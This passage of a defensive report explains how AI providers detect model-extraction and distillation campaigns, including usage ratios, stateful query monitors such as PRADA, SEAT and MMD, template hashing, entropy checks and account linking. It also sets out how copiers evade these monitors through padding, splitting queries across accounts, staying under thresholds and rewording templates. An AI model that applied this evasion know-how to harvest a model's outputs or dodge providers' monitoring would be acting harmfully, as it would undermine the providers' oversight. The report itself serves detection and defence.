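That comparison is sometimes slow. In a case from Anthropic's September report, criminals used one stolen AI key for roughly three weeks. They used it for break-ins, not distillation, but someone distilling a model could collect a lot of answers in that time.

A thief inside the customer's own systems is even harder to notice. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes an intrusion in which the attacker's traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own IP addresses. SecurityBrief US describes another case, in which an intruder got into a company's cloud account and switched on AI services. If an extraction campaign did the same, the IP address, payment details and company name would all be genuine, and the provider could detect the campaign only by the change in use.

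### Use that does not fit the plan

The three account signals that the US agencies recommended in September 2026 compare an account's use with what the customer bought. They help detect both fake accounts that pass identity checks and real accounts that a laboratory shares among its staff. The agencies say that Chinese AI companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers. SecureWorld reports that StepFun, one of the companies named, spread sessions across pools of employees' accounts. Accounts in real employees' names could pass many of the email and payment checks.

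The subscription-to-usage ratio can be calculated by dividing the value of the tokens an account uses, at normal API prices, by its subscription fee. The ratio is useful only for flat-fee plans, because a pay-as-you-go customer's bill rises with use. Maximum use from the first day is suspicious because most people try a new tool before they rely on it, while an operator replacing a banned account already has work waiting. Enterprise-scale throughput is surprising on a plan meant for one person, though it would be ordinary on a large company's contract.

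In an invented example, a provider has 100,000 personal subscribers who each pay $100 a month, and 200 of the accounts belong to a campaign. One of the 200 opens on Monday morning, reaches its usage limit by lunchtime, and runs 25 requests at once through the night. In its first week it uses $1,000 worth of tokens. The fee for that week is about $25, so the ratio of usage to fee is about 40.

The provider flags accounts that have a ratio above 20, reach their limit on the first day, or keep more than 20 requests running at once for an hour. The account fails all three checks. The results across all subscribers, also invented, are less clear.

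| Check | Campaign accounts flagged, of 200 | Honest accounts flagged, of 99,800 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio above 20 | 160 | 2,000 | 7% |
| Limit reached on first day | 140 | 1,000 | 12% |
| Over 20 requests at once for an hour | 120 | 500 | 19% |
| All three | 90 | 60 | 60% |

If the three checks were independent, the expected number of honest accounts failing all of them would be only 0.1. The example has 60 because the signals are correlated. A programmer who subscribes to run several coding agents overnight, for instance, could easily fail all three. Flagging only accounts that fail all three greatly improves precision, but it misses 110 of the 200 campaign accounts.

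An operator who works out the thresholds can stay below them. If each account in the example halved its use, its ratio would fall to 20, low enough to pass the first check, but the campaign would need twice as many subscriptions to get the same number of answers. The operator could also wait a few weeks before using new accounts, or buy old ones.

Paganini reports that the advisory also lists round-the-clock use as a sign. This has the same weakness as the throughput check, since legitimate agents and servers also run at night. eSecurity Planet warns that busy enterprise customers can generate some of the same signals.

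An account that belongs to a proxy service is not necessarily being used for extraction. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) explains that some customers of these services are researchers and students who live in countries where US companies don't sell access, or who cannot afford the official price. A service may be breaking the provider's terms even if most of its customers only want help with work such as a thesis. The provider has to look at the queries to distinguish these customers from a laboratory collecting training data.

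## Monitoring the stream of queries from one source

A single query proves little, so a monitor keeps earlier queries from the same account, API key or network address and judges them together. Researchers call this stateful detection. Between 2017 and 2021, they built several such monitors for classifiers, models that sort each input into one of a fixed set of categories. In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested a similar approach on text.

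### How much a customer has covered

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes an early monitor that estimates how much of a model a customer could already reproduce. The monitor is designed for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of questions about the input, such as whether a loan applicant is over 40. Each route through the questions ends at a leaf, which covers a box-shaped region of possible inputs.

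For every leaf, the monitor records the lowest and highest value of each feature in the customer's queries. Suppose a leaf covers ages 20 to 40 and incomes from zero to $50,000, and the customer's queries there cover ages 25 to 35 and incomes from $10,000 to $40,000. The customer's ranges form a box with an area of 10 × 30,000 = 300,000, and the leaf has an area of 20 × 50,000 = 1,000,000, so the customer has covered 30% of the leaf. The monitor adds up the boxes for each category and averages the categories' percentages, giving more weight to categories that are common in the training data. It issues a warning when the result passes a limit set by the model's owner.

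This calculation doesn't work for features such as a person's home state, which have no lowest or highest value. For those, Kesarwani and colleagues had the monitor train a decision tree on the customer's queries and the answers they received, much as a copier would. The monitor then measures how much this tree reduces uncertainty about the categories of test examples, and divides that by the reduction the original tree achieves. This takes more computing, because the monitor has to store each customer's queries and retrain that customer's tree as new ones arrive.

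The monitor can also score customers jointly. In one experiment, ten simulated copiers each sent 1,000 queries to the same model. The score was 28% for a single copier, 51% for the highest-scoring group of three and 69% for the highest-scoring group of five. A copier with five accounts could therefore be well over halfway to a complete copy while each account scored much lower on its own.

Kesarwani and colleagues did not report a false positive rate, and it might be high. A bank that ran all its loan applicants through the model would cover most of the leaves without intending to copy it.

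### Distances between queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, made the same objection, and added that measuring coverage this way would not work for neural networks, whose categories have much more complicated boundaries. Their own monitor, PRADA, looks at how a customer's queries relate to one another. It handles each new query as follows:

1. It notes the category that the model assigned to the query, and measures the distance to the nearest stored query in that category.
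2. It adds this distance to the customer's list. To save memory, it stores the query itself only if the distance is large enough.
3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, it removes extreme values and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

PRADA applies the Shapiro–Wilk test to the distances, using the statistic W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)². The term x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean distance, and the constants aᵢ are derived from the normal distribution for that sample size. W is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed, and PRADA raises an alarm when W drops below a threshold.

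Distances between random points in a bounded space are close to normally distributed, and Juuti and colleagues expected the same of distances between honest customers' queries. People copying image classifiers often had only a few suitable pictures, so they made more by changing the pixels of each one by a fixed amount. Many of the distances between their queries were therefore nearly equal, so the distribution had spikes instead of a bell curve.

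On a model that recognised handwritten digits, PRADA detected two extraction attacks after 120 and 130 queries, soon after the attacker had switched from real images to altered ones. It did not detect an attack that began with 5,000 random images until query 5,560. It raised no alarms on the blocks of 50 benign queries.

Detection was harder for traffic signs. The threshold that avoided all false alarms missed one attack out of four, because that attack's larger pixel changes happened to produce distances like those between real photographs. A stricter threshold caught all four, and Juuti and colleagues reported its false positive rate as 0.1% of blocks. That figure excludes their test with a series of photographs of the same sign, like those an approaching car would take, which caused many false alarms. The omission matters because a traffic-sign model could very plausibly receive queries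 from a car's camera.

A copier can also add dummy queries chosen to restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least three to ten times as many dummies as useful queries, and found that simple dummies such as random noise did not work. They acknowledged that a copier could avoid PRADA by splitting the queries among enough accounts.

PRADA has a more basic weakness, which is that it misses most of the more successful attacks. In simulations reported in *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021), some copiers sent ordinary photographs from other collections. After 500 queries, PRADA had caught 4.4% of those using one collection and 1.6% of those using another, and students trained on these photographs were about 79% accurate. PRADA caught over 94% of copiers who altered a few suitable pictures, but their students were only 41% to 43% accurate.

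SEAT, a monitor that Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, looks for near-duplicates among an account's queries. It applies to model extraction the stateful detection that Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) used against people trying to fool an image classifier with slightly altered pictures. SEAT first trains an encoder, a network that turns each image into an embedding. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), this training is adversarial, meaning that it includes deliberately altered examples, so small changes to a picture should not hide its resemblance to the original. SEAT then counts the similar pairs among the account's queries and flags the account if there are too many.

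According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the original tests, SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of benign accounts across 13 sets of image queries. Copiers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. This is a useful obstacle, but only to copiers who need similar images. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues point out that SEAT is ineffective against someone who sends natural photographs that don't resemble one another.

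### Comparing queries with the training data

To catch copiers who use natural photographs, a monitor can check whether a customer's queries resemble the model's training data. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) did this with VarDetect in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*. VarDetect uses a variational autoencoder, a network that here compresses each image into 32 numbers. They trained the network to place real training images in one region and noisy versions of them in another.

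VarDetect keeps each customer's last 100 queries. It compares their compressed forms with those of the training images using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure that is close to zero when two sets of data come from the same distribution. If the MMD exceeds a threshold, VarDetect raises an alarm. A single odd query doesn't trigger an alarm, because honest customers send those too and the alarms would overwhelm the security team.

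At a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect caught copiers who sent random, altered or unrelated images to three classifiers. It did not flag honest customers, even when they sent images from categories missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar traffic signs. At a threshold of 1.0, it missed copiers who sent unrelated photographs to two of the three classifiers. Pal and colleagues recorded only whether each type of user triggered an alarm, so these tests do not give a false positive rate.

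In a test on a classifier of clothing pictures, blocking copiers as soon as the alarm went off cut the accuracy of a student model trained on unrelated photographs from 81% to 12%. But a student trained on altered clothing pictures still reached 75.5%, down from 84.7%, probably because the copier had collected enough answers before the alarm.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues built HODA, a monitor that measures how difficult each query is for the model. During training, a classifier tends to settle on a label for a typical image earlier than for an unusual one. HODA keeps several versions of the classifier saved during training and runs each new query through all of them. If five successive versions label a picture cat, dog, dog, dog and dog, the label settled at the second version, so the picture is fairly easy. A picture whose label changed at the last version is hard.

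HODA counts how many of a customer's queries fall at each level of difficulty. It measures how far the resulting histogram differs from the usual one as 1 − r, where r is the correlation between them. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues drew 40,000 random samples of normal images and set the threshold at the largest value any sample produced. The table gives results for a classifier of small photographs. The last three columns show the detection rate for copiers who altered suitable pictures and for copiers who sent photographs from two other collections, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

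| Monitor | Queries seen | Benign users flagged | Altered pictures | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 500 | 0.05% | 96.7% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| VarDetect | 100 | 0.15% | 100% | 0.7% | 16.6% |
| VarDetect | 500 | 0.13% | 100% | 73.8% | 100% |
| HODA, 11 versions | 100 | 0.02% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are excellent, but the test was favourable to HODA. The simulated honest users sent pictures from the same collection that Sadeghzadeh and colleagues had used to define normal traffic, while real customers would send their own. HODA also has to run every query through 11 versions of the model, or five in a reduced variant. Even after 4,000 queries, it could not reliably catch copiers who sent unrelated photographs to this classifier if 90% of their queries were normal images.

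Later work in this direction includes *FDINet* (2023), which measures how far the features of a customer's queries deviate from those of the training set.

### What breaks with open-ended text

Most of these monitors were designed for the machine-learning services of their time, which typically classified images or rows of a table. Such inputs have a fixed size and range, and the training data shows what normal ones look like. Copiers usually lacked good examples of their own, so they had to send artificial or unrelated inputs, which made their queries stand out.

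A language model accepts almost any text, so nobody can say what fraction of possible prompts a customer has covered. Its answers don't fall into fixed categories, so PRADA can't compare a query with earlier ones in the same category, and HODA can't check when the category stopped changing. Running several saved versions of a very large model on every query would also be extremely expensive.

Near-duplicate queries are also weaker evidence of copying when the queries are text. A law firm summarising 5,000 contracts may send the same instruction 5,000 times, while someone copying the model may reword every prompt. The model's training data is a poor guide to normal use, because it may include the textbook questions that a copier sends but not the law firm's private contracts.

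When Liu and colleagues applied PRADA's original method to text queries, it did about as well as random guessing, flagging 51.6% of benign users' streams and 49.0% of copiers' streams. SEAT's original method flagged 14.3% of benign users and 15.0% of copiers.

They then adapted both methods, using text embeddings and setting new thresholds from benign traffic. Flagging unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones improved detection. For SEAT, this increased the average detection rate from 33.9% to 78.2%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 7% to 13%. Copiers' text queries can evidently be either more alike or less alike than ordinary ones, depending on how the copier produces them.

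### Comparing a window with past traffic

Liu and colleagues' own detector uses MMD, as VarDetect did, but compares a customer's queries with the provider's past traffic instead of the model's training data. The provider needs a collection of past queries that it believes to be benign, but doesn't need examples of attacks or a theory of how copiers write their queries.

The detector embeds the queries in a traffic window, draws an equally large batch of past queries and calculates how similar the queries are within each set and between the two. For a batch X of m past queries and a window Y of n new ones, the formula is:

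MMD²(X, Y) = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out comparing a query with itself. The function k gives the similarity of two embeddings as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them. The similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as the distance grows, and σ controls how quickly it falls. Liu and colleagues average the results for four values of σ so that the detector doesn't depend too heavily on one value. In words, MMD² is the average similarity within the past batch, plus the average similarity within the window, minus twice the average similarity between them.

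In an invented example, a batch of three past queries contains a question about Python, a request for a recipe and a draft cover letter. The three pairs have similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which average 0.3. The window contains three questions from medical exams, whose pairs have similarities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.5. If the nine similarities between the two sets average 0.25, MMD² is 0.3 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25, or 0.3. For a window of ordinary queries, all three averages would be about 0.3 and MMD² would be about zero.

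The score is never zero in practice, because two random samples of ordinary queries always differ a little. To measure this variation, the detector compares 1,000 pairs of past batches. It sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the resulting scores.

This threshold should flag about 5% of benign windows, and it flagged 5.3% when the detector compared each window with a single past batch. By default, the detector averages a window's scores against 20 past batches. Averaging makes the score vary less, but the threshold still comes from single comparisons, so far fewer benign windows exceed it. Averaging over five batches gave nearly the same results as 20 and took less time.

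### How well it worked

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairs of query sets, one from a copying method and one representing normal use. The pairs came from four scenarios:

- a copier asking medical questions, compared with medical queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations (one pair);
- questions about Wikipedia passages inside a fixed prompt template, compared with the same kind of question without the template (one pair);
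- queries that a method called MeaeQ selects from Wikipedia text, compared with film reviews, news articles or posts from a hate-speech dataset (four pairs);
- queries made from Wikipedia text to copy older language models, compared with questions and sentences from standard test sets (eight pairs).

Each window held 1,500 queries. The copier sent 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of them, and the rest were benign. The table compares the MMD detector with three alternatives that Liu and colleagues adapted to the same test. The Mahalanobis method measures how far each query lies from the centre of past traffic, adjusting for that traffic's spread, and averages these distances over the window.

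| Detector | Benign windows flagged | 5% from copier | 10% from copier | 25% from copier | All from copier | Average over five shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 90.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% | 88.9% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% | 77.5% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% | 49.3% |

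The Mahalanobis method was better at finding the most diluted campaigns, but its false alarms would make it hard to use. A provider that checked 10,000 benign windows a week would have to investigate about 1,420 false alarms with Mahalanobis and about 30 with MMD.

The 90.5% average depends on the shares of copier queries that Liu and colleagues chose, and the results varied widely between the pairs. When 5% of the window came from the copier, the detector caught every window containing the fixed prompt template. It caught only 4% of those that mixed copier queries made from Wikipedia text with ordinary questions from the SQuAD test set. SQuAD is also based on Wikipedia, so the copier's queries and the honest ones covered similar topics.

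The false positive rate is also less certain than it looks. Six of 2,100 windows were flagged, but Liu and colleagues drew these windows from the same few collections, so many queries appeared in more than one window. More importantly, every collection was narrow. If normal traffic consists entirely of film reviews, passages from Wikipedia will stand out. A provider's real traffic includes code, homework and contracts, and the mixture changes from week to week. Khilar (2026) ran the same test on real chat traffic in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, and the false alarm rate was 11.6% instead of the intended 1%.

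The detector also depends on past traffic being free of copiers' queries. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding such queries to the reference collection. When they made up 1% of the collection, the detection rate for windows in which 5% of queries came from the copier fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 10%, the detector flagged 93.9% of benign windows and none of the windows in which 10% of queries came from the copier. The detector was in effect treating the campaign as part of normal traffic, so traffic without it looked abnormal.

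This is a serious practical problem, because a provider can't be sure that its past traffic is free of campaigns it never noticed. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a trusted set of queries and controlling what is added to it later. Long-standing customers whose business the provider knows would be a sensible source, although their queries may not represent those of new customers.

### Padding

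Padding, the mixing of ordinary queries into a campaign's traffic, weakens every monitor that judges a stream as a whole. If a share ρ of the window comes from the copier and the rest is ordinary, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for a window containing only the copier's queries. That value was 0.3 in the invented example, so the expected MMD² would be 0.075 with half the window from the copier, 0.003 with 10%, and 0.00075 with 5%. If the threshold were 0.001, the detector would typically catch the campaign at 10% and miss it at 5%.

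A larger window helps because random variation in MMD² shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of queries. On five of the pairs, Liu and colleagues found that when the campaign made up 5% of the traffic, the detection rate rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 queries to 74.4% with windows of 1,500. By the same arithmetic, if a copier halves the campaign's share of the traffic, the provider needs a window about four times as large. The provider can't keep enlarging the window indefinitely, because larger windows also make the test more sensitive to harmless changes in what customers ask, and those changes don't average out.

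Lowering the threshold is another option. Moving it from the 95th percentile to the 90th raised the detection rate at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%, but also raised the false positive rate from zero to 1.6% of windows.

The older monitors have similar limits. With a threshold of 0.25 on the clothing classifier, VarDetect caught copiers when 15% of their queries served the attack but not when 5% did. A copier who stays at 5% has to send 19 padding queries for every useful one, which makes copying slower and more expensive. The cost may rise less than 20-fold, though, because padding queries can be short and ask for short answers. A proxy service may pay nothing for padding, since its customers supply ordinary queries and pay for them.

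A copier can instead choose useful queries that look more like normal traffic. Liu and colleagues tried this with MeaeQ on a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. At a 5% share, the detection rate fell from 84% to 70%, but the student's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.4%. Since guessing would score about 50%, the copier lost roughly a third of what the student had learned. At a share of 10% or more, the detector still caught every window. Liu and colleagues caution that a more determined copier might do better, for example by paraphrasing prompts or searching a larger pool. Some mathematical results show that no monitor can detect a campaign whose queries follow exactly the same pattern as honest ones.

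### Splitting

A monitor that evaluates each account separately needs enough queries from that account. At the average rates in the 2026 disclosures, an Alibaba account at the campaign's peak would have filled a window of 1,500 queries in less than two days, and a Zhipu account in five to six days. An account in Moonshot's ten-day operation would have needed about nine months. A smaller window would fill sooner but make the detector much less sensitive to padding.

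Combining several accounts in one window solves the shortage of queries but dilutes the campaign. Suppose a copier has 50 accounts and each sends 30 queries a week, for a total of 1,500. If the provider combines them with 950 equally active honest accounts, the campaign makes up 5% of the traffic. With 9,950 honest accounts, its share is 0.5%, and the expected MMD² is 100 times smaller than at 5%.

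If the provider knew which 50 accounts were the copier's, it could fill a window with their queries alone. Unless the accounts were also padded, every query in that window would be the copier's, and MMD caught every window of that kind in Liu and colleagues' tests. Splitting therefore works mainly by keeping the provider from grouping the right accounts together.

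## Reading prompts for signs of harvesting

A provider can also judge queries by the output they request, because campaigns tend to request answers that are much more useful as training data than others. Reading prompts can expose copiers whose account details are genuine. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. A US developer like xAI could open an account with its real name and card.

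### Requests that produce training data

To teach a student model to reason, a copier needs questions, answers and the working between them, in a format that software can split into parts. The Frontier Model Forum describes copiers collecting such sets from images and PDFs as well as text. A harvesting script requests full working in the same format every time, even for easy questions, and then goes to the next question, whereas a person who wants an explanation usually reads it and asks a follow-up.

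Anthropic reported that DeepSeek gave Claude finished responses and asked it to write out the reasoning behind them. This reasoning is a reconstruction, but a student model can still learn to imitate its steps. It is probably less useful than the original reasoning, as summaries of reasoning were in OpenAI's tests.

Honest developers want to see reasoning too. O’Shei argues that it is often the first indication that an automated agent is going wrong.

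A grading request contains a task, a candidate answer and a rubric (a list of criteria with points for each). The score can guide a student's reinforcement learning. So can a ranking of several answers, because training can favour the higher-ranked ones. In one common method, the student attempts each task many times and training reinforces the attempts that beat the average. With 500 tasks and 16 attempts at each, one round of training generates 8,000 grading requests. The same tasks may come back with new answers, and the scores should rise as the student improves. A company testing its chatbot before a release might grade one answer to each of 500 questions and then send nothing until the next release.

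In bulk task generation, the copier asks for problems as well as solutions. A prompt might request 50 new programming exercises of a set difficulty, each with a solution and automatic tests. The tests can grade the student model's attempts during training, so no human has to. Difficulty matters because if the model passes or fails every attempt at a task, the results don't show which attempts were better. Volume can help distinguish this from ordinary use, since a teacher might also request exercises in bulk but is unlikely to need 10,000 for a class of 30.

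A cleaning request includes a transcript, often of a conversation with a model, and asks for a tidier version. Copiers want to remove false starts and mentions of another company's product because a student model learns to imitate everything in its supervised fine-tuning examples. Anthropic found that Xiaomi had used Claude to turn long conversations into cleaner exchanges, and to write both sides of imagined conversations between a developer and a model. Xiaomi also had Claude reconstruct the software environments of recorded coding sessions, where a student model can make its own attempts at a task instead of only imitating the recorded one.

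The transcripts may contain text that the provider's own model wrote. Zhipu, for example, passed Claude's reasoning back through Claude. A provider that keeps fingerprints of its responses could check whether long passages written for one account appear in another account's prompts. One match is weak evidence, because people share answers with colleagues and post them online, but thousands of matches across dozens of accounts would suggest that someone is pooling the answers.

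A systematic sweep applies the same instruction to every item on a list, such as the topics in a chemistry syllabus or the functions in a programming library. Varied answers are valuable for training a student model. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, found that synthetic data made in several ways kept helping a model throughout training, while the benefit of data made in one way levelled off. Its experiments used rewritten web text, but someone copying a model has the same reason to avoid collecting thousands of similar answers.

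One method on the Frontier Model Forum's list might leave none of these signs. The copier sends the same prompts to the teacher and the student, trains a third model to tell the two sets of answers apart, and adjusts the student until the third model no longer can. The copier can use prompts on any subject and doesn't need to ask for reasoning, grades or new tasks.

### Finding a shared template

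The "expert data analyst" prompt in Anthropic's example was suspicious only because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations of it. To detect this, a provider has to group similar prompts from different accounts before counting them. If 400 accounts sent 40,000 variations, each account sent an average of 100, which a real analyst might send in two weeks. A provider that looked for individual accounts sending unusually many of these prompts could miss all 400.

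The provider first normalises the text, which means removing differences that don't matter. Software converts everything to lower case, strips punctuation and extra spaces, and replaces details such as places, dates and file names with labels. Take two invented prompts:

- You are an expert data analyst. Explain why sales fell in Leeds in 2024.
- You are a skilled data analyst. Explain why sales fell in Porto in 2023.

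After normalisation, both end with "explain why sales fell in [place] in [year]", and only "an expert" and "a skilled" still differ.

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text. Identical texts always have the same hash, so a provider can count how many accounts sent a given passage without comparing the passages themselves. This would be enough to find Alibaba's fixed prompt. But with an ordinary hash, changing one letter produces a completely different code, so the two analyst prompts would not match.

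To find near-duplicates, the provider breaks each text into overlapping runs of words, called shingles. The similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Each normalised analyst prompt has 12 three-word shingles. The two prompts share eight of 16 distinct shingles, so J is 8/16, or 0.5. Without normalisation, they would share only five of 19, and J would be 0.26.

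Comparing every pair among a million prompts would take about 500 billion comparisons. MinHash, a method from the early days of web search, avoids most of them. It puts each text's shingles through, say, 128 different hash functions and keeps the smallest result from each. The chance that two texts share the smallest result for a given function equals J, so the analyst prompts should match on about 64 of their 128 numbers.

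The provider then divides the 128 numbers into 32 groups of four and compares two texts only if they match on every number in at least one group. The chance of such a match is 1 − (1 − J⁴)³², which is 87% for the analyst prompts but only 0.3% for a pair with a J of 0.1. If two variations have no matching group, a third that resembles both will often connect them.

In a group of near-duplicate prompts, the words that stay the same form the template, and the provider can tell what the sender is using it for from the words that change. An online shop's template might contain a different order number each time. A harvester might work through a list of programming languages, sending 200 requests for each.

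A short template can be hard to detect in long requests. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange on average. A 40-word template would barely affect the similarity of two texts that long, so the provider should fingerprint the opening instructions separately from any documents or code that follow.

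A shared template is weak evidence if it comes from popular software. Thousands of unconnected developers may use the same open-source coding agent, which puts the same instructions at the start of every request. The provider can keep a list of public templates and ignore them, but a copier could then use one of those templates and put its own requests in the part that varies.

Copiers can also reword their templates, and some operators already use similar tactics for other purposes. Anthropic describes a China-based app studio that renamed parts of its code across more than 20 versions of a fraudulent dating app to defeat app stores' similarity checks.

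CNAS proposes that companies share hashes of suspicious prompts through a common database, as technology companies do for terrorist content. This could reveal a campaign that spreads its queries across several providers. Ordinary hashes would match only identical prompts. MinHash values would also match slightly altered prompts, but they reveal more about the original text, because anyone who holds them can estimate how closely a guess resembles it.

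### Grouping prompts by meaning

If a copier rewords every prompt so that no three-word run survives, J falls to zero, but embeddings can still show that the prompts have similar meanings. The provider clusters queries whose embeddings lie close together and examines the groups.

Embeddings often capture the subject of a request better than its purpose. A request to mark an essay on the French Revolution may be closer to a request to write one than to a request to score Python code. An analyst looking for grading prompts needs to group the two scoring requests together. One solution is to use a small language model to reduce each prompt to its instruction, such as "score a text against criteria", and then embed only the instruction.

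The share of each account's traffic that falls inside a cluster is more informative than the cluster's size, because requests to fix an error would form an enormous cluster on any coding service. Suppose two clusters each contain 40,000 queries from 400 accounts. In one, those queries make up 3% of the accounts' traffic, so the accounts are mostly doing other things. In the other, they make up 95%, so the accounts seem to exist for a single purpose. That purpose could be harvesting, or the accounts could belong to customers of an app that does one job and asks each customer to supply their own API key.

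### Measuring how evenly a source covers tasks

To look for sweeps, the provider needs a catalogue of tasks and a program that assigns each query to one of them. It can then calculate the entropy of a source's queries, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of queries that belong to task i. H is zero if every query concerns the same task and reaches its maximum, log₂ K, if the queries are spread equally over all K tasks.

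Suppose a catalogue has eight areas, such as coding, medicine and customer service, with eight tasks in each. The entropy of queries across the 64 tasks is at most log₂ 64, or 6 bits. This total is the sum of two terms, the entropy across areas and the average entropy within them, weighted by each area's share of the queries. Each term can be at most 3 bits.

A customer-support bot receives 60% of its questions about deliveries, 20% about refunds, 10% about passwords and 5% about each of two other matters. A coding team splits its queries among the eight coding tasks at 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 5%, 3%, 1% and 1%. A harvester copying coding ability splits its queries evenly, sending 12.5% to each coding task. The table also includes an invented university chatbot and a harvester trying to copy general reasoning ability.

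| Source | Entropy across areas | Entropy within areas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-support bot | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Coding team | 0 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Coding harvester | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| University chatbot | 2.60 | 2.20 | 4.80 |
| General harvester | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |

In this example, only the entropy within areas separates both harvesters from everyone else. A provider that flagged high total entropy would flag the university before the coding harvester. One that flagged traffic confined to a single area would flag the support bot and the coding team along with the coding harvester, and would miss the general harvester.

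This helps to reconcile Anthropic's emphasis on concentrated traffic with the broad campaign Google reported. A campaign can target a narrow ability through a wide range of tasks, and Anthropic's own account of DeepSeek mentions reasoning "across diverse tasks". Whether a campaign looks narrow or broad depends partly on how finely the provider divides its catalogue.

Exact counts can also be a sign of harvesting. If 10,000 queries were spread at random across eight equally popular tasks, each task would receive about 1,250, typically give or take 33. A count of exactly 1,250 for every task would suggest that someone had set a quota.

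A harvester could avoid suspicion by copying the coding team's proportions, but the rarest tasks would make up only 1% of its queries. It would need 125,000 queries instead of 10,000 to collect 1,250 answers for each of those tasks. It could hide without the extra queries by giving each of eight accounts a different task. Every account would have an entropy of zero, and the even coverage would appear only when the provider combined them. Small accounts are also difficult to judge, because 20 queries can't produce an entropy above 4.3 bits, however large the campaign.

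Honest customers can also cover topics very evenly. A company comparing models before buying one may run a test suite with the same number of questions on every topic. But it would probably send the same questions to each new model version, while a harvester gains more from asking new questions.

### Trained classifiers

A provider can train a classifier on labelled examples of harvesting and ordinary prompts. Anthropic has built several, including one that detects prompts meant to elicit reasoning for use as training data. A classifier can recognise a grading request that is in another language or shares no wording with earlier ones, which a search for templates would miss. But its training examples come mostly from campaigns the provider has already found, so a new method may get past it. Providers can generate some examples themselves. According to 新智元, OpenAI used six AI models as attackers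 in its internal tests.

Classifiers can also check what the model writes. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's classifiers scan for protected reasoning in the instructions its model sends to outside tools. This check doesn't depend on recognising the prompt that caused the leak.

A classifier will misjudge many individual requests, so the provider should add up the flags for each account. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of harvesting requests and 1% of ordinary ones. An ordinary account that sends 1,000 requests gets about ten flags. A campaign account that hides 100 harvesting requests among 900 ordinary ones gets about 99, so it still stands out.

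The errors won't fall evenly on honest customers, although that calculation assumes they will. A company that marks language exams sends almost nothing but grading requests, and the classifier might flag 900 out of 1,000. It would correctly identify them as grading requests, but the prompts may not show whether anyone is training a model on the grades.

### Honest customers who look like harvesters

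AI companies sell tools that generate the same kinds of request. OpenAI has offered graders that score a model's answer from 0 to 1, with partial credit, although it is now withdrawing them. OpenAI's documentation describes one type in which the customer writes a fixed template, software inserts each new answer into it, and a language model scores the answer. Microsoft's reinforcement fine-tuning service also requires a grader, whose scores guide the customer's model during training. A provider knows which customers use its own tools, but other customers may have built similar systems.

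Generating synthetic data is just as common. Red Hat describes InstructLab, a tool for customising models that organises its starting examples in a taxonomy and then systematically generates more across it. Doubleword, which sells access to models for large batches of work, used its own service to generate 10,000 question-and-answer pairs for training a customer-support model, controlling their topics and difficulty. A similar batch sent to another provider could match a template, cover its topics evenly and set off a classifier for synthetic data.

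Size wouldn't distinguish a training dataset for a shop's support bot from a campaign either. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of ways to make a model's answers less useful to copiers, considers the possibility that a few thousand queries could be enough to copy a model's abilities. Subject matter might be a better guide. The shop's data should mostly concern its products, delivery times and refund policy, while a laboratory building a general model needs problems from many settings. A copier could set every problem in an imaginary shop, but the model being trained would then learn mostly about shops.

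## Linking accounts that act together

Two accounts that send prompts from the same template may belong to one operator, or may just use the same software. To find out, a provider checks whether the accounts share anything besides their prompts, such as a payment card or a device. Once it has linked a group of accounts, it can put their queries in one traffic window without mixing in other customers' queries, and it can act against the whole group at once.

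### Building an account graph

An account graph is a network of accounts in which a line between two accounts represents evidence that one operator controls both. To build one, a provider chooses attributes to compare, weights them by rarity, scores pairs of accounts and groups the pairs with high scores. A person then reviews the groups.

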